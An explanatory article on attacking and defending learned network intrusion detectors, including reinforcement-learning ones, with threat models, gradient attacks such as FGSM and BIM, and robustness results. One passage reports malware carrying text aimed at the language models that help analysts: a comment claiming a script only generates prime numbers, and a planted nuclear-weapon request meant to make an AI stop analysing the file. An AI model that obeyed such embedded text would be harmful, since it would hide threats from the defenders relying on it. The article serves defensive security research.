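# Attacks on reinforcement-learning and other learned intrusion detectors, and the defences against them

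## The learned parts of an intrusion detector and where reinforcement learning enters

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors network traffic, or the activity on a single computer, and raises an alert when something looks malicious. The older kind compares traffic with a database of signatures, which are byte sequences or other marks of known attacks, so it misses new ones. Statistical detectors instead profile normal users and flag departures from the profile, an approach that *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk, 2024) traces back to 1987. Machine learning followed, and later deep neural networks. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has been part of the field since Xu and Xie applied it to sequences of system calls in 2005.

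A learned detector is usually a chain of steps rather than a single model, and several of those steps take their settings from data. These settings include the range for scaling each feature, the model's weights, and the threshold above which the detector raises an alert. An attacker can target any of them, so it helps to know what each one does when the detector processes an ordinary connection.

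### From packets to an alert

Suppose a laptop connects to a web server, sends 12 packets totalling 1,800 bytes, receives 10 packets totalling 9,000 bytes, and closes the connection after two seconds. A sensor on the network captures the packets, and a program then condenses them into a flow, a single row of statistics about the whole connection. CICFlowMeter, which was used to create the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's public dataset *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, treats the direction of the first packet as "forward" and computes many statistics separately for each direction. It ends a TCP flow when the connection closes and a UDP flow, which has no formal ending, after a timeout such as 600 seconds. The row has more than 80 features, including the duration, packet counts, packet lengths and the gaps between packets.

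Many of these columns can be calculated from a few others. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for eight of them. The laptop's connection lasted 2,000,000 microseconds, so its forward packet rate is 12 × 10⁶ / 2,000,000 = 6 per second, and its byte rate is 10,800 × 10⁶ / 2,000,000 = 5,400 per second.

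Neural networks train badly on rows where one number is 2,000,000 and the next is 6, so the following step brings all features to a common range. The usual choice is min-max scaling:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the smallest and largest values of that feature in the training data. If the training flows lasted between 0 and 120 seconds, the two-second connection gets a scaled duration of about 0.017, and a shift of 0.01 in the scaled value corresponds to 1.2 seconds. Features without a natural order, such as the protocol, become columns of zeros and ones, one column for each possible value. *Application of deep reinforcement learning to intrusion detection for supervised problems* (Lopez-Martin, Carro and Sanchez-Esguevillas, 2020) turned the 41 features of an older dataset, NSL-KDD, into 38 scaled columns and 84 binary ones, 122 in total. The steps from raw traffic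 to this row of numbers make up the feature pipeline.

The model takes the row as input and returns a score. If the score is above the threshold, the detector raises an alert, and a person or an automatic rule responds, for instance by blocking the traffic or revoking an account's access.

### Classifiers, anomaly detectors and their errors

A supervised classifier learns from flows labelled as benign, malicious or a specific type of attack, and its score is the probability it assigns to "malicious". The labels take the most work because, as Lopez-Martin and colleagues point out, there is no automatic way to identify intrusions, so people usually do it by hand and store the results. The CSE-CIC-IDS2018 team avoided much of that work by staging the attacks itself, so it could label each flow from the attack schedule, the addresses, the ports and the protocol.

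Experiments on learned detectors often reuse a few such collections. NSL-KDD, from the University of New Brunswick (UNB), is a cleaned-up version of a 1999 dataset, with 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records. UNSW-NB15, from the University of New South Wales (UNSW), combines normal activity with nine types of synthetic attack in 100 GB of raw traffic, and describes each record with 49 features, including the class label. CICIDS2018, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, covers seven attack scenarios against a mock organisation of 420 machines and 30 servers. None of these datasets perfectly represents a live network, and UNB acknowledges this about NSL-KDD.

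An anomaly detector can do without examples of attacks. It learns what benign traffic looks like and scores each new flow by its distance from that. The standard model for this is the autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes a row of d features into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original row from them. Training on benign flows makes the rebuilding accurate for benign flows, and the hope is that it stays poor for everything else. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error,

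score(x) = (1/d) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value of feature i. Take three scaled features. If a benign flow (0.20, 0.10, 0.05) comes back as (0.21, 0.12, 0.05), the score is about 0.0002. A flow (0.20, 0.90, 0.05) that comes back as (0.22, 0.30, 0.06) scores 0.12, nearly all of it from the middle feature.

Someone still has to choose the threshold, and the choice trades two kinds of error against each other. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of malicious inputs that the detector labels benign. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it labels malicious. In terms of counts,

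FNR = FN / (FN + TP) and FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

where TP and TN are the correctly labelled malicious and benign inputs, and FN and FP are the two kinds of mistake. An operator might place the threshold so that 1% of a held-back set of benign flows lie above it. On a network with a million benign flows a day that still means some 10,000 false alarms, which is why operators feel pressure to raise the threshold, and every increase lets more attacks through.

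Papers use "anomaly-based" and "signature-based" differently. Lopez-Martin and colleagues call any machine-learning detector "anomaly-based", including one that learned from labels, while Zhang and colleagues class supervised neural networks as signature-based. It is safer to check what data a model learned from than to rely on the name.

### Labelling flows by trial and reward

In an RL detector, reinforcement learning replaces the usual procedure for training a classifier. In Merzouk's setup, the state is the feature row of one flow, the action is a label (benign or malicious), and the reward is +1 if the label is right and −1 if it is wrong. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training tries to find the policy that collects the most reward. Many algorithms do this using Q-values. Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s, with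 each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step it lies in the future.

Zhang and colleagues train a deep Q-network, which is a neural network that reads the 76 scaled features of a CICIDS2018 flow and returns two Q-values, one per label. Each training step draws two flows at random from the dataset and treats one as the current state s and the other as the next state s′. The network gives s the label with the higher Q-value, except that early in training it often picks at random in order to explore. The true label settles the reward r. Training then moves Q(s, a) towards the target

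target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the possible labels a′ of the next flow.

They set γ to 0.001. With Merzouk's rewards, if the best Q-value for the next flow is 1, a correct label has the target 1 + 0.001 × 1 = 1.001 and a wrong label has −1 + 0.001 × 1 = −0.999. The next flow adds only about 0.001 to each target. Without that term, the network learns by least squares to predict whether each label is right, as an ordinary classifier does.

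The small γ makes this easy to see, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Because the next flow is a random draw, its best Q-value has the same average, call it c, whichever label the agent has just given. Q(s, a) should therefore settle at

Q(s, a) = (2p − 1) + γc

where p is the probability that label a is right for a flow with those features. The term γc is the same for both labels, so the higher Q-value always belongs to the more probable label. A large γ mainly adds noise. At γ = 0.9 the Q-values of a near-perfect detector grow to about 10, and the targets become roughly 10 for a correct label and 8 for a wrong one. The network then has to find a difference of 2 underneath a much larger term that comes from an unrelated flow.

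Lopez-Martin and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their own model as "a classifier disguised as a DRL algorithm", where DRL is deep reinforcement learning. They also found that the discount factor γ must be very low for good results. *Deep Q-Learning based Reinforcement Learning Approach for Network Intrusion Detection* (Alavizadeh, Jang-Jaccard and Alavizadeh, 2021) provides weak support for this finding. On NSL-KDD, its detector reached an accuracy of 0.781 at γ = 0.001, 0.747 at γ = 0.1 and 0.758 at γ = 0.9. The lowest γ gave the best result, but accuracy was higher at 0.9 than at 0.1, contrary to what the argument predicts. The paper gives one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to chance.

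Their counts for γ = 0.9 also show how accuracy can hide missed attacks. The detector labelled 3,517 of 12,605 attack records as normal, an FNR of 28%, while its FPR was 7%. Among outsiders' attempts to gain access to a machine, a class that was rare in the training data, it labelled 69% as normal.

Some newer designs keep the traffic in order. *Dueling Deep Q-Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a training environment that presents flows by timestamp, so each state is followed by the one that actually came next. One flow may now carry information about the next, so the discounted future term can vary with the current state. But the label the agent chooses still does not affect which flow arrives, so the future term remains equal for both actions. The best policy is again to choose the more probable label for each state.

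Lopez-Martin and colleagues list several advantages of reinforcement learning: the reward can be any function, even one without a gradient; the network is small and fast; and updating it on new data is simple. The flexibility in choosing a reward did not matter much in their own tests, where a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for an incorrect one did better than the more elaborate functions they tried. Updating on live traffic is more interesting, but it needs a reward for each flow, and therefore a true label, which live traffic lacks. Anyone who claims that an RL detector "adapts" to its network should explain where those labels would come from.

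The finished detector is still a neural network that maps scaled features to a label. Zhang and colleagues added a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities, to their trained network, and the resulting classifier labelled 99.78% of their test flows correctly. As Merzouk argues, such a detector also inherits the known weakness of deep networks that small, carefully calculated changes to the input can flip the output.

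### Steering other detectors

Reinforcement learning can also work alongside classifiers without replacing them. *A context-aware robust intrusion detection system* (Sethi, Rupesh and colleagues, 2020) describes a system with several classifiers, each tied to a context. The same sample can get different labels in different contexts. According to Zhang and colleagues, a reinforcement-learning agent serves as the voting mechanism that helps to evaluate the classifiers' outputs. Someone testing such a system has to consider the agent as well as the classifiers, since a change that leaves most classifiers right may still lead the agent to favour the one that is wrong.

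*Adversarial environment reinforcement learning algorithm for intrusion detection* (Caminero Fernández, López Martín and Carro Martínez, 2019) adds a second agent to the classifier's training. The classifier earns reward for correct labels. The second agent receives the opposite reward and chooses which recorded flows the classifier trains on next, so training concentrates on flows the classifier gets wrong. In an unbalanced dataset, these often belong to rare attack types, and the method did especially well on under-represented labels. Its overall weighted accuracy was above 0.8, and its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number, was above 0.79.

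The word "adversarial" in that title can mislead, because the second agent selects among recorded flows and never alters them. "Adversarially trained" usually describes a detector trained on traffic that somebody has disguised, whereas this detector is trained only on difficult traffic.

### Choosing a response

A response agent reads alerts and acts on the network, for example by isolating a host. Alavizadeh and colleagues mention an early proposal of this type, an agent on routers that learns from passing traffic and tries to keep traffic away from a victim server. By contrast, they note that their own detector involves "no real action performed to the environment".

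A response agent's action partly determines its next state. For example, an isolated host sends no more traffic, so the alerts it would have caused never appear. The discount factor therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that isolating an infected machine brings an immediate penalty of 2, because its users cannot work, and that leaving it alone brings no penalty now but a penalty of 1 at each of the next ten steps. With γ = 0.9, the discounted penalty for doing nothing is 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 5.9, so the agent does better to isolate the machine. With γ = 0.001, which suits an RL detector, the same sum is about 0.001, so the agent leaves the intruder in place.

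When an RL detector mislabels a flow, it loses one reward, but the next flow is unaffected. A response agent's errors can carry forward. If a false alert leads it to cut off a healthy server, the traffic and later alerts change, and so does the experience the agent learns from if it is still learning.

### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

Attacks on these systems differ first in when they happen. Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that a trained detector labels it benign, without altering the detector itself. Poisoning means changing what the detector learns from. An attacker can add or relabel training flows, supply one extreme value that stretches the range used for min-max scaling, slip malicious traffic into the "benign" data used to train an autoencoder, or falsify the rewards of an agent that keeps learning. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that leaves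 the detector's behaviour normal except on inputs that carry a pattern chosen by the attacker.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how the output responds to a small change in each feature. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and may work from the detector's outputs alone or, as in Merzouk's black-box experiments, train a substitute model and use the changes that fool the substitute against the real detector.

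The FNR is the natural measure of evasion, since only someone sending malicious traffic has a reason to disguise it. Overall accuracy understates the damage because it also counts harmless flows. In the test set of Zhang and colleagues, 38% of the flows are malicious, so an attack that raised the FNR by 50 percentage points would lower accuracy by only 19. Poisoning can aim to raise either the FNR or the false positive rate, because operators soon ignore a detector that raises alerts all day on harmless traffic.

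## Stating what the attacker knows, can change and wants

A threat model is a written statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Testers need one before they run any tests, because a result means little without it. For example, an attack that hides 90% of malicious flows is alarming if the attacker needs only one infected laptop, but it hardly matters if the attacker needs the administrator's password, since anyone with that password can switch the detector off.

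The labels "white-box" and "black-box" are too loose to describe what an attacker knows. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) collects contradictory definitions. The white-box attacker has the training data in one paper but not in another, while one "black-box" attacker has ready-made models for the same task. It is safer to list each thing the attacker knows separately.

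### Five kinds of power

In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who already controls at least one machine inside the monitored network and wants to extend that control without being noticed. They ask how much power this attacker has over the training data, the feature set, the trained model, the detector's output, and the traffic itself.

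A company that trains its own detector usually keeps the training data on a well-protected machine. A vendor's data sits in the vendor's network, so an attacker would have to break into the vendor too, but could then attack every customer at once. If the detector is retrained on recent traffic, an attacker may also be able to add samples to the training set through an infected laptop. Apruzzese and colleagues call this unfeasible for attackers who cannot read the training data, because they cannot check whether their samples were included. That seems too strict. Such an attacker cannot be sure of success, but sending slightly odd traffic every day for a month takes little effort, so a defender would be unwise to rule the attack out.

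Partial knowledge of the features is much easier to get. Network detectors all work from packets or from statistics about them, so an experienced attacker can guess that duration and byte counts matter. Full knowledge is harder to get because a company may store raw packets and compute the flows only just before training, so even stolen training data would not reveal the final features. To calculate gradients directly, an attacker also needs the model's parameters, and getting those would require access to one of the best-guarded machines on the network.

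An attacker has power over the output if they can submit traffic and see the detector's verdict, which lets them look for a disguise by trial and error. On a live network, each attempt risks an alert, which goes to the administrator rather than the attacker. The attacker can still get feedback if the system automatically blocks suspicious connections, by seeing which ones get through. They could also read the detector's logs, though this is unlikely, or buy the same commercial product and experiment on it in private.

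The team's 2022 view that only skilled and highly motivated attackers would buy the product now looks optimistic. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes a private test lab that the security company Sophos linked to ransomware operations. One virtual machine ran Sophos's product, another ran CrowdStrike's, and a third had no protection, for comparison. AI agents read security research, ran the experiments and reported the results. These products protect individual computers and do not watch network flows, but the same approach would work on a network detector that anyone can buy. Someone testing a commercial detector should therefore assume that the attacker can query a copy without limit, although the copy will lack the customer's settings and traffic.

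The last power concerns where the attacker makes the change. An attacker who controls the software that computes the features can raise the duration with one edit to the feature row. Without that control, the malware has to delay its packets, which also changes the packet rate. Yet of the 39 attack scenarios in the team's survey of research up to March 2021, only five changed the traffic, and 18 assumed full knowledge of the model.

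Apruzzese and colleagues consider the most realistic attacker to be one who changes real traffic, knows some of the detector's features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data. Even this attacker can do harm. In a 2019 experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, which Apruzzese and colleagues single out, such changes cut the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%.

### Acting on the network or editing the data

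Research on response agents has also tended to assume too strong an attacker. Earlier experiments often let the attacker add noise to the agent's observations or change its rewards. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) argue that this is unrealistic in network defence because the observations come from logs, databases and traffic records, which ordinary measures such as encryption can protect. An intruder able to alter them despite such protection would have little need to start by fooling the agent.

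An attacker with one compromised machine can, however, make it copy files to another host or make requests fail, and the sensors will record these events correctly. The attacker then has to work out which observation would push the agent towards a bad decision, and which actions on the network would probably produce that observation. The second step limits the attacker, because many observations that would fool the agent are ones the machine cannot produce. The attacker may want the agent to perform worse in general, or to take a particular action.

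The team built FARLAND to study such attacks. In this framework, a response agent learns to defend a network while simulated users go about their work. In a 10-node example, the best-performing agents learned to lure a data thief into a fake network. When the thief also imitated ordinary users during training, without tampering with the agent's data, an agent with the same settings failed to learn a suitable policy, and the thief stole the real data most of the time. This result comes from one small simulation.

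The argument is weaker for detectors that read logs from the hosts themselves. A cryptographic signature can show that nobody changed a log entry after the host signed it, but not that a compromised host recorded the truth. A tester should assume that the attacker controls everything a compromised host reports but can influence other hosts' reports only indirectly.

### What an attacker can reach in each part

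The table applies the same reasoning to each learned part. A graph builder links hosts, flows or processes into a graph. Stored experience is the collection of past states, actions and rewards that a reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly trains on.

| Learned part | Who can reach it directly | Influence through traffic or host activity | What corruption would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | Sensor administrator, software supplier | The attacker shapes the values in a row but not the formulas | Malicious flows get ordinary-looking rows: missed attacks |
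| Scaling statistics | Whoever runs the training | Possible if the ranges update on recent traffic; one extreme flow can move a maximum | Differences between flows shrink: mostly missed attacks |
| Score model | Whoever runs the training, vendor | Possible if the model retrains on live traffic | Missed attacks of a chosen kind, or a backdoor |
| Threshold | Administrator | Possible if it follows recent scores, or if false alarms persuade the operator to raise it | Too high: missed attacks. Too low: false alarms |
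| Graph builder | Administrator; on a compromised host, the intruder | The attacker can add connections or processes but can rarely remove those of other machines | A malicious host blends in, or its innocent neighbours look guilty |
| Labels or rewards | Analysts, authors of labelling rules or reward functions | Possible if labels or rewards depend on events that the attacker can stage | The detector learns wrong answers; a response agent learns to hold back or to isolate healthy hosts |
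| Stored experience | Whoever runs the training machine | Possible if the agent keeps learning while in use | The agent learns the same false lesson repeatedly: missed attacks or harmful responses |

Most entries in the third column depend on whether the part updates while in use. Freezing the detector after training removes most of the indirect ways to poison it, but attackers can still evade it, and it slowly goes out of date.

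A threat model needs to list missed attacks and false alarms separately, because an attacker can use false alarms to cause missed attacks. Suppose a detector raises 80 alerts a day, four of them real, and the analysts have time to check 100, so they see all four. Now an intruder sends harmless but odd traffic that sets off 900 more alerts. If the analysts pick 100 of the 980 at random, each real alert has only about a 10% chance of being read. The detector's FNR has not changed, but the company now misses about nine in ten of the attacks that the detector caught. Defenders can at least see from such a flood that something is wrong. If a response agent acts on the alerts, the flood can also do damage directly, since each false alarm may take a working machine offline.

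### A threat model for a small company

For example, an accounting firm with 40 employees might run its own autoencoder on data from a flow sensor at the office router. Every Sunday, the system refits its scaling ranges, model and threshold on the week's flows that raised no alert. It emails alerts to one administrator, and nothing blocks traffic automatically. A threat model for this detector could read as follows.

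| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Copy 20 GB of client files to an outside server within 30 days without setting off an investigation |
| Starting position | Control of one employee's laptop after a phishing email |
| Knowledge of features | Guesses that duration, byte counts and packet rates matter; does not know the full list |
| Knowledge of scaling, model and threshold | None |
| Feedback | None, except that the laptop still has its connection |
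| Training data | Cannot read it; can add to it, because flows without alerts enter Sunday's refit |
| Possible changes | Timing, size and destination of the laptop's own traffic, plus extra harmless connections |
| Limits | Cannot alter other machines' traffic; 20 GB must still leave the network |
| Out of scope | Administrator access to the sensor or the training machine |

A simulated attack is a fair test only if it still achieves the attacker's goal. Stealing 20 GB of files over 30 days means sending an average of about 7.7 kB per second. The attacker can slow the transfer down or split it up, but a simulated attack that cuts the outgoing bytes to almost nothing no longer steals the files.

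Two tests follow from the entries. One disguises traffic without feedback from the detector, and the other feeds in slightly unusual traffic over several Sundays to see whether the baseline drifts. A gradient test with full access to the model is still useful as a worst case, but it does not represent this attacker. The firm should also revise the entries when the system changes. For example, if the administrator turns on automatic blocking, the attacker starts to get feedback.

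### What attackers do in practice

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that involved calculated changes to a model's input. The study also examined data from a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and in a small subset of the rest the study found decades-old tricks.

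The effort an attack takes is a likely reason. The researchers also looked at a 2021 contest in which participants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of how much time an attack takes, and real attackers care about time.

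*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same view to network detectors and argues that the practical threat is simple changes made blindly. It cites Apruzzese's team for the absence of gradient attacks and adds no observations of its own, so the evidence for that absence still comes largely from phishing.

Attackers target learned defences when doing so takes little effort. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), written for the security group Cisco Talos, reviews malware containing text meant to mislead the language models that help analysts examine suspicious files. It covers 84 samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family contains a comment telling AI tools that the script is harmless and only generates prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, the same comment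 appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four actors. The best techniques changed the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. A serious weakness of these techniques is that the text has to be readable, so defenders can always search for it.

State-linked groups have also used the technique. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026) reports that a Russia-aligned group put a request for help with a nuclear weapon into a malicious script. According to the security company ESET, the group aimed to make an AI system stop analysing the file. These cases show that attackers expect defenders to use AI and that they copy easy techniques from one another, though none of the cases involves flow features or anomaly scores.

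Collected malware samples can make the danger seem greater than it is. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples of AI-enabled malware and found only 12 in its customers' production environments. Much of the rest was research code or material for testing security products.

Records of attacks can also understate it, because they contain only what somebody noticed. The 9,000 phishing samples were pages the detector was uncertain about, so they would not have included a page that a well-calculated change had made the detector confidently classify as benign. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) explains that Talos's search tool looks for traces of AI in file metadata. A flow with slightly altered timing leaves no such trace, so the tool would miss it.

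Uneven detection can greatly skew the record of attacks. If attackers use two methods 100 times each, and defenders catch half of the first kind but only 2% of the second, the record will show 50 cases of the first and two of the second. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* acknowledges that attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it yet, and calls for forensic research on inputs made this way. A company can help by keeping raw packet captures for as long as storage and privacy rules allow, then running the old traffic through a later detector to look for attacks that the first one missed.

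## Measuring how small feature changes mislead an RL detector

The usual laboratory test of an RL detector assumes a far stronger attacker than the one in the accounting firm's threat model. This white-box attacker may edit every number in the feature row, as long as no scaled feature changes by more than the perturbation budget ε. The tester alters each malicious flow within this budget and measures the FNR on the altered flows.

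In the earlier example, where the training flows lasted between 0 and 120 seconds, ε = 0.01 allows a change of 1.2 seconds and ε = 0.1 allows 12 seconds. The test does not measure whether the edited row could describe real traffic, which needs a separate check.

### Why many small changes add up

A Q-network's decision depends on the difference between its two Q-values, the margin

m(x) = Q(x, malicious) − Q(x, benign)

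and the detector raises an alert when the margin is above zero. Suppose for now that the margin is a weighted sum of the features, with weight wᵢ for feature i. Adding a change δᵢ to each feature then moves the margin by Σ wᵢδᵢ. To push it down as far as possible, the attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight by ε and raises every feature with a negative weight by ε. In symbols, δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ), and the margin falls by

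ε · Σ |wᵢ|

Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on 76 features. If every weight had size 0.5, a budget of ε = 0.01 would lower the margin by 0.01 × 76 × 0.5 = 0.38.

Each of the 76 features moves the margin by only 0.005, but they all push the same way, so together they move it by 0.38. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the margin by about 0.01 × 0.5 × √76 ≈ 0.04. Behzadan and Munir (2017) likewise note in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* that calculated changes mislead models far more often than random noise does, even when the noise is much larger.

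Whether 0.38 is enough depends on the flow. With rewards of +1 and −1, the earlier formula for Q(s, a) gives a margin of 4p − 2, where p is the probability that the flow is malicious. The discounted future term cancels because it is the same for both labels. A flow with p = 0.59 has a margin of 0.36 and would now get past the detector. An obvious attack has a margin close to 2, and hiding it would take a budget of about 0.053.

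### The gradient attacks

A neural network is not a weighted sum, but close to any given flow it behaves much like one. The gradient ∇m(x), which lists how fast the margin rises with each feature, takes the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues devised for image classifiers, relies on this. It uses the loss J, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and changes the input to increase it:

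x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here y is the true label and the gradient is taken with respect to the input.

A Q-network needs one extra step. It simply picks the label with the higher Q-value, and a tiny change to the input rarely alters that pick, so a loss based on the pick has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, solved this by passing the Q-values through a softmax when they computed the attack, while the agent itself went on picking the highest value. With two labels, the softmax gives

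p(malicious) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

For a malicious flow the loss is J = −log p(malicious), and its gradient is

∇J = −(1 − p(malicious)) · ∇m

The factor 1 − p(malicious) is positive, so it does not affect the sign. FGSM therefore becomes x′ = x − ε · sign(∇m(x)), the same rule as in the linear case.

Zhang and colleagues use a targeted version, which reduces the loss for the label "benign" instead of increasing it for "malicious". With two labels, the gradient of that loss is p(malicious) · ∇m, so in exact arithmetic both versions change the flow in the same way. On a computer they can differ, because 1 − p(malicious) gets close to zero when the detector is very confident.

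The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one. Starting from δ₀ = 0, it computes

δₙ₊₁ = Clip(δₙ − α · sign(∇m(x + δₙ)))

where Clip cuts any feature's total change back to the range from −ε to ε. On a linear margin, BIM ends up where FGSM does. On a curved one it can do much better. Suppose that raising one feature lowers the margin by 0.3 over the first 0.03 of the change, after which the margin climbs again at the same rate. With ε = 0.1, FGSM jumps the full distance and leaves the margin 0.4 higher than it was. BIM with steps of 0.01 reaches the low point and then stays close to it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same method, often with a random starting point inside the budget.

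### From game-playing agents to detectors

Huang and colleagues used FGSM to attack agents that played four Atari games. In many cases, a budget of 0.001 cut the agent's score by at least half. Agents trained as deep Q-networks (DQNs) were more susceptible than those trained with the TRPO or A3C algorithms. However, errors build up from move to move in a game but not in an RL detector, so a drop in game score is a poor guide to the detector's FNR.

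Zhang and colleagues mention that Sethi and colleagues had already attacked their own context-aware system with the JSMA method. *Evading deep reinforcement-learning-based network intrusion detection with adversarial attacks* (Merzouk, Delas and colleagues, 2022) appears to be the first paper to use FGSM and BIM on a DQN detector, and both attacks worsened the detector's performance. *Étude de la vulnérabilité des systèmes de détection d'intrusion par apprentissage* (Delas, 2023) reports a similar result with FGSM and PGD on three datasets, including one from a water-treatment plant.

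Testing a single vulnerable agent cannot show whether the training algorithm or the network makes it vulnerable, so Merzouk, Neal and colleagues (2024) varied both in *Adversarial robustness of deep reinforcement learning-based intrusion detection*. They trained agents with five algorithms. DQN and its extension QRDQN, which estimates the spread of future rewards as well as their average, choose labels by Q-value. PPO, TRPO and A2C (a close relative of A3C) adjust the probability of each label directly, so their margin is the difference between the two scores that enter the softmax.

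The networks had 16 shapes, with 1, 2, 4 or 8 hidden layers of 32, 64, 128 or 256 units. The datasets were NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CICIoV2024, which records messages between components inside a 2019 Ford car. The team trained each of the 240 configurations 70 times with different random seeds, producing 16,800 agents. It then attacked the malicious test records with FGSM and BIM at perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.1.

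### Similar detectors, very different failures

The table gives average results for some of the agents on UNSW-NB15, with ε = 0.1 for both attacks. The clean F1 score is measured on unaltered test data.

| Agent | Clean F1 | FNR, FGSM | FNR, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 1 layer of 256 units | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DQN, 4 layers of 256 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| TRPO, 1 layer of 256 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
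| TRPO, 8 layers of 256 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| A2C, 1 layer of 32 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| A2C, 4 layers of 256 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A one-layer DQN and a four-layer A2C agent perform almost equally well on clean data, but under attack the DQN misses nearly all intrusions and the A2C agent misses 7%. This difference can't be predicted from their clean scores. Averaged over all 16 network shapes, the false-negative rate under FGSM was 0.27 for A2C, 0.31 for TRPO, and about 0.8 or 0.9 for the other three algorithms.

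A2C is not the safe choice on every dataset. On the car data, where nearly every agent was perfect before the attack, A2C had the highest average FNR, about 0.8, and TRPO had the lowest, at 0.37. On NSL-KDD, the four-layer A2C agent that did so well on UNSW-NB15 missed 65% of attacks. Some of these misses may not be due to the attack, since the agent's clean F1 score of 0.78 is consistent with an FNR of up to 36%. Testers should therefore always report the FNR from before the attack alongside the FNR after it.

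Random seeds also affect the results. The four-layer DQN's figure of 0.48 has a standard deviation of 0.15 over 70 runs, so two teams that each trained one such agent could easily report 0.35 and 0.6.

### Overfitting and underfitting

Merzouk, Neal and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to overfitting and underfitting. An overfitted agent has memorised details of its training data, and small changes to those details can change its output. An underfitted agent has learned a rule that is too crude and also easy to fool.

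A2C fits this account fairly well. On UNSW-NB15, its smallest networks had the lowest clean scores and the highest FNR under attack, and wider networks improved both. On the simpler NSL-KDD, bigger networks scored higher on the training data but lower on the test data, which is typical of overfitting. Their FNR under attack also rose, from about 0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.7.

Overfitting explains the TRPO results less well. On UNSW-NB15, TRPO's clean test score was 0.95 for all 16 network shapes, yet its FNR under FGSM ranged from 0.10 to 0.87. Its training score never exceeded its test score, so there was no sign of memorisation. The one-layer DQNs are also hard to explain, because they had the best clean scores of any DQN and still missed 99% of perturbed attacks. On the car data, agents with perfect scores differed widely in robustness. The team acknowledges that overfitting does not explain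 every result.

The effect of network depth is just as puzzling. For DQN, QRDQN and PPO, deeper networks failed at smaller budgets, but above a certain budget shallow networks failed faster. The article puts that budget at an ε of 0.3 to 0.4 on UNSW-NB15, but presumably means 0.03 to 0.04, since its largest budget is 0.1.

Ordinary supervised detectors show a simpler trend. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) trained networks with one to five hidden layers on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. All five had an F1 score of 0.997 or 0.998 on clean data. Under FGSM at ε = 0.1, the one-layer network missed 30% of attacks and the five-layer network missed all of them. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that with so few input features, each extra layer adds a lot of complexity for an attacker to exploit.

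These results do not directly contradict the ones for DQN, because the two studies scaled their features differently and values of ε are comparable only under the same scaling. elShehaby and Matrawy standardised their features, so an ε of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. Some of their features had outliers hundreds of standard deviations from the mean, and for those 0.1 is a tiny part of the range.

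The DQN trend also depends on the attack. Four layers of 256 units seem much safer than one layer under FGSM (0.48 against 0.99), but only slightly safer under BIM (0.92 against 0.99). Most of the apparent benefit of depth arose because FGSM failed to find changes that existed within the same budget.

### Are some agents only hiding their gradients?

The same doubt applies to the agents that resisted both attacks. FGSM and BIM follow the gradient, so they fail if the gradient gives no useful direction, even when a small change would fool the detector. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it has misled many image-classifier researchers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on it. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

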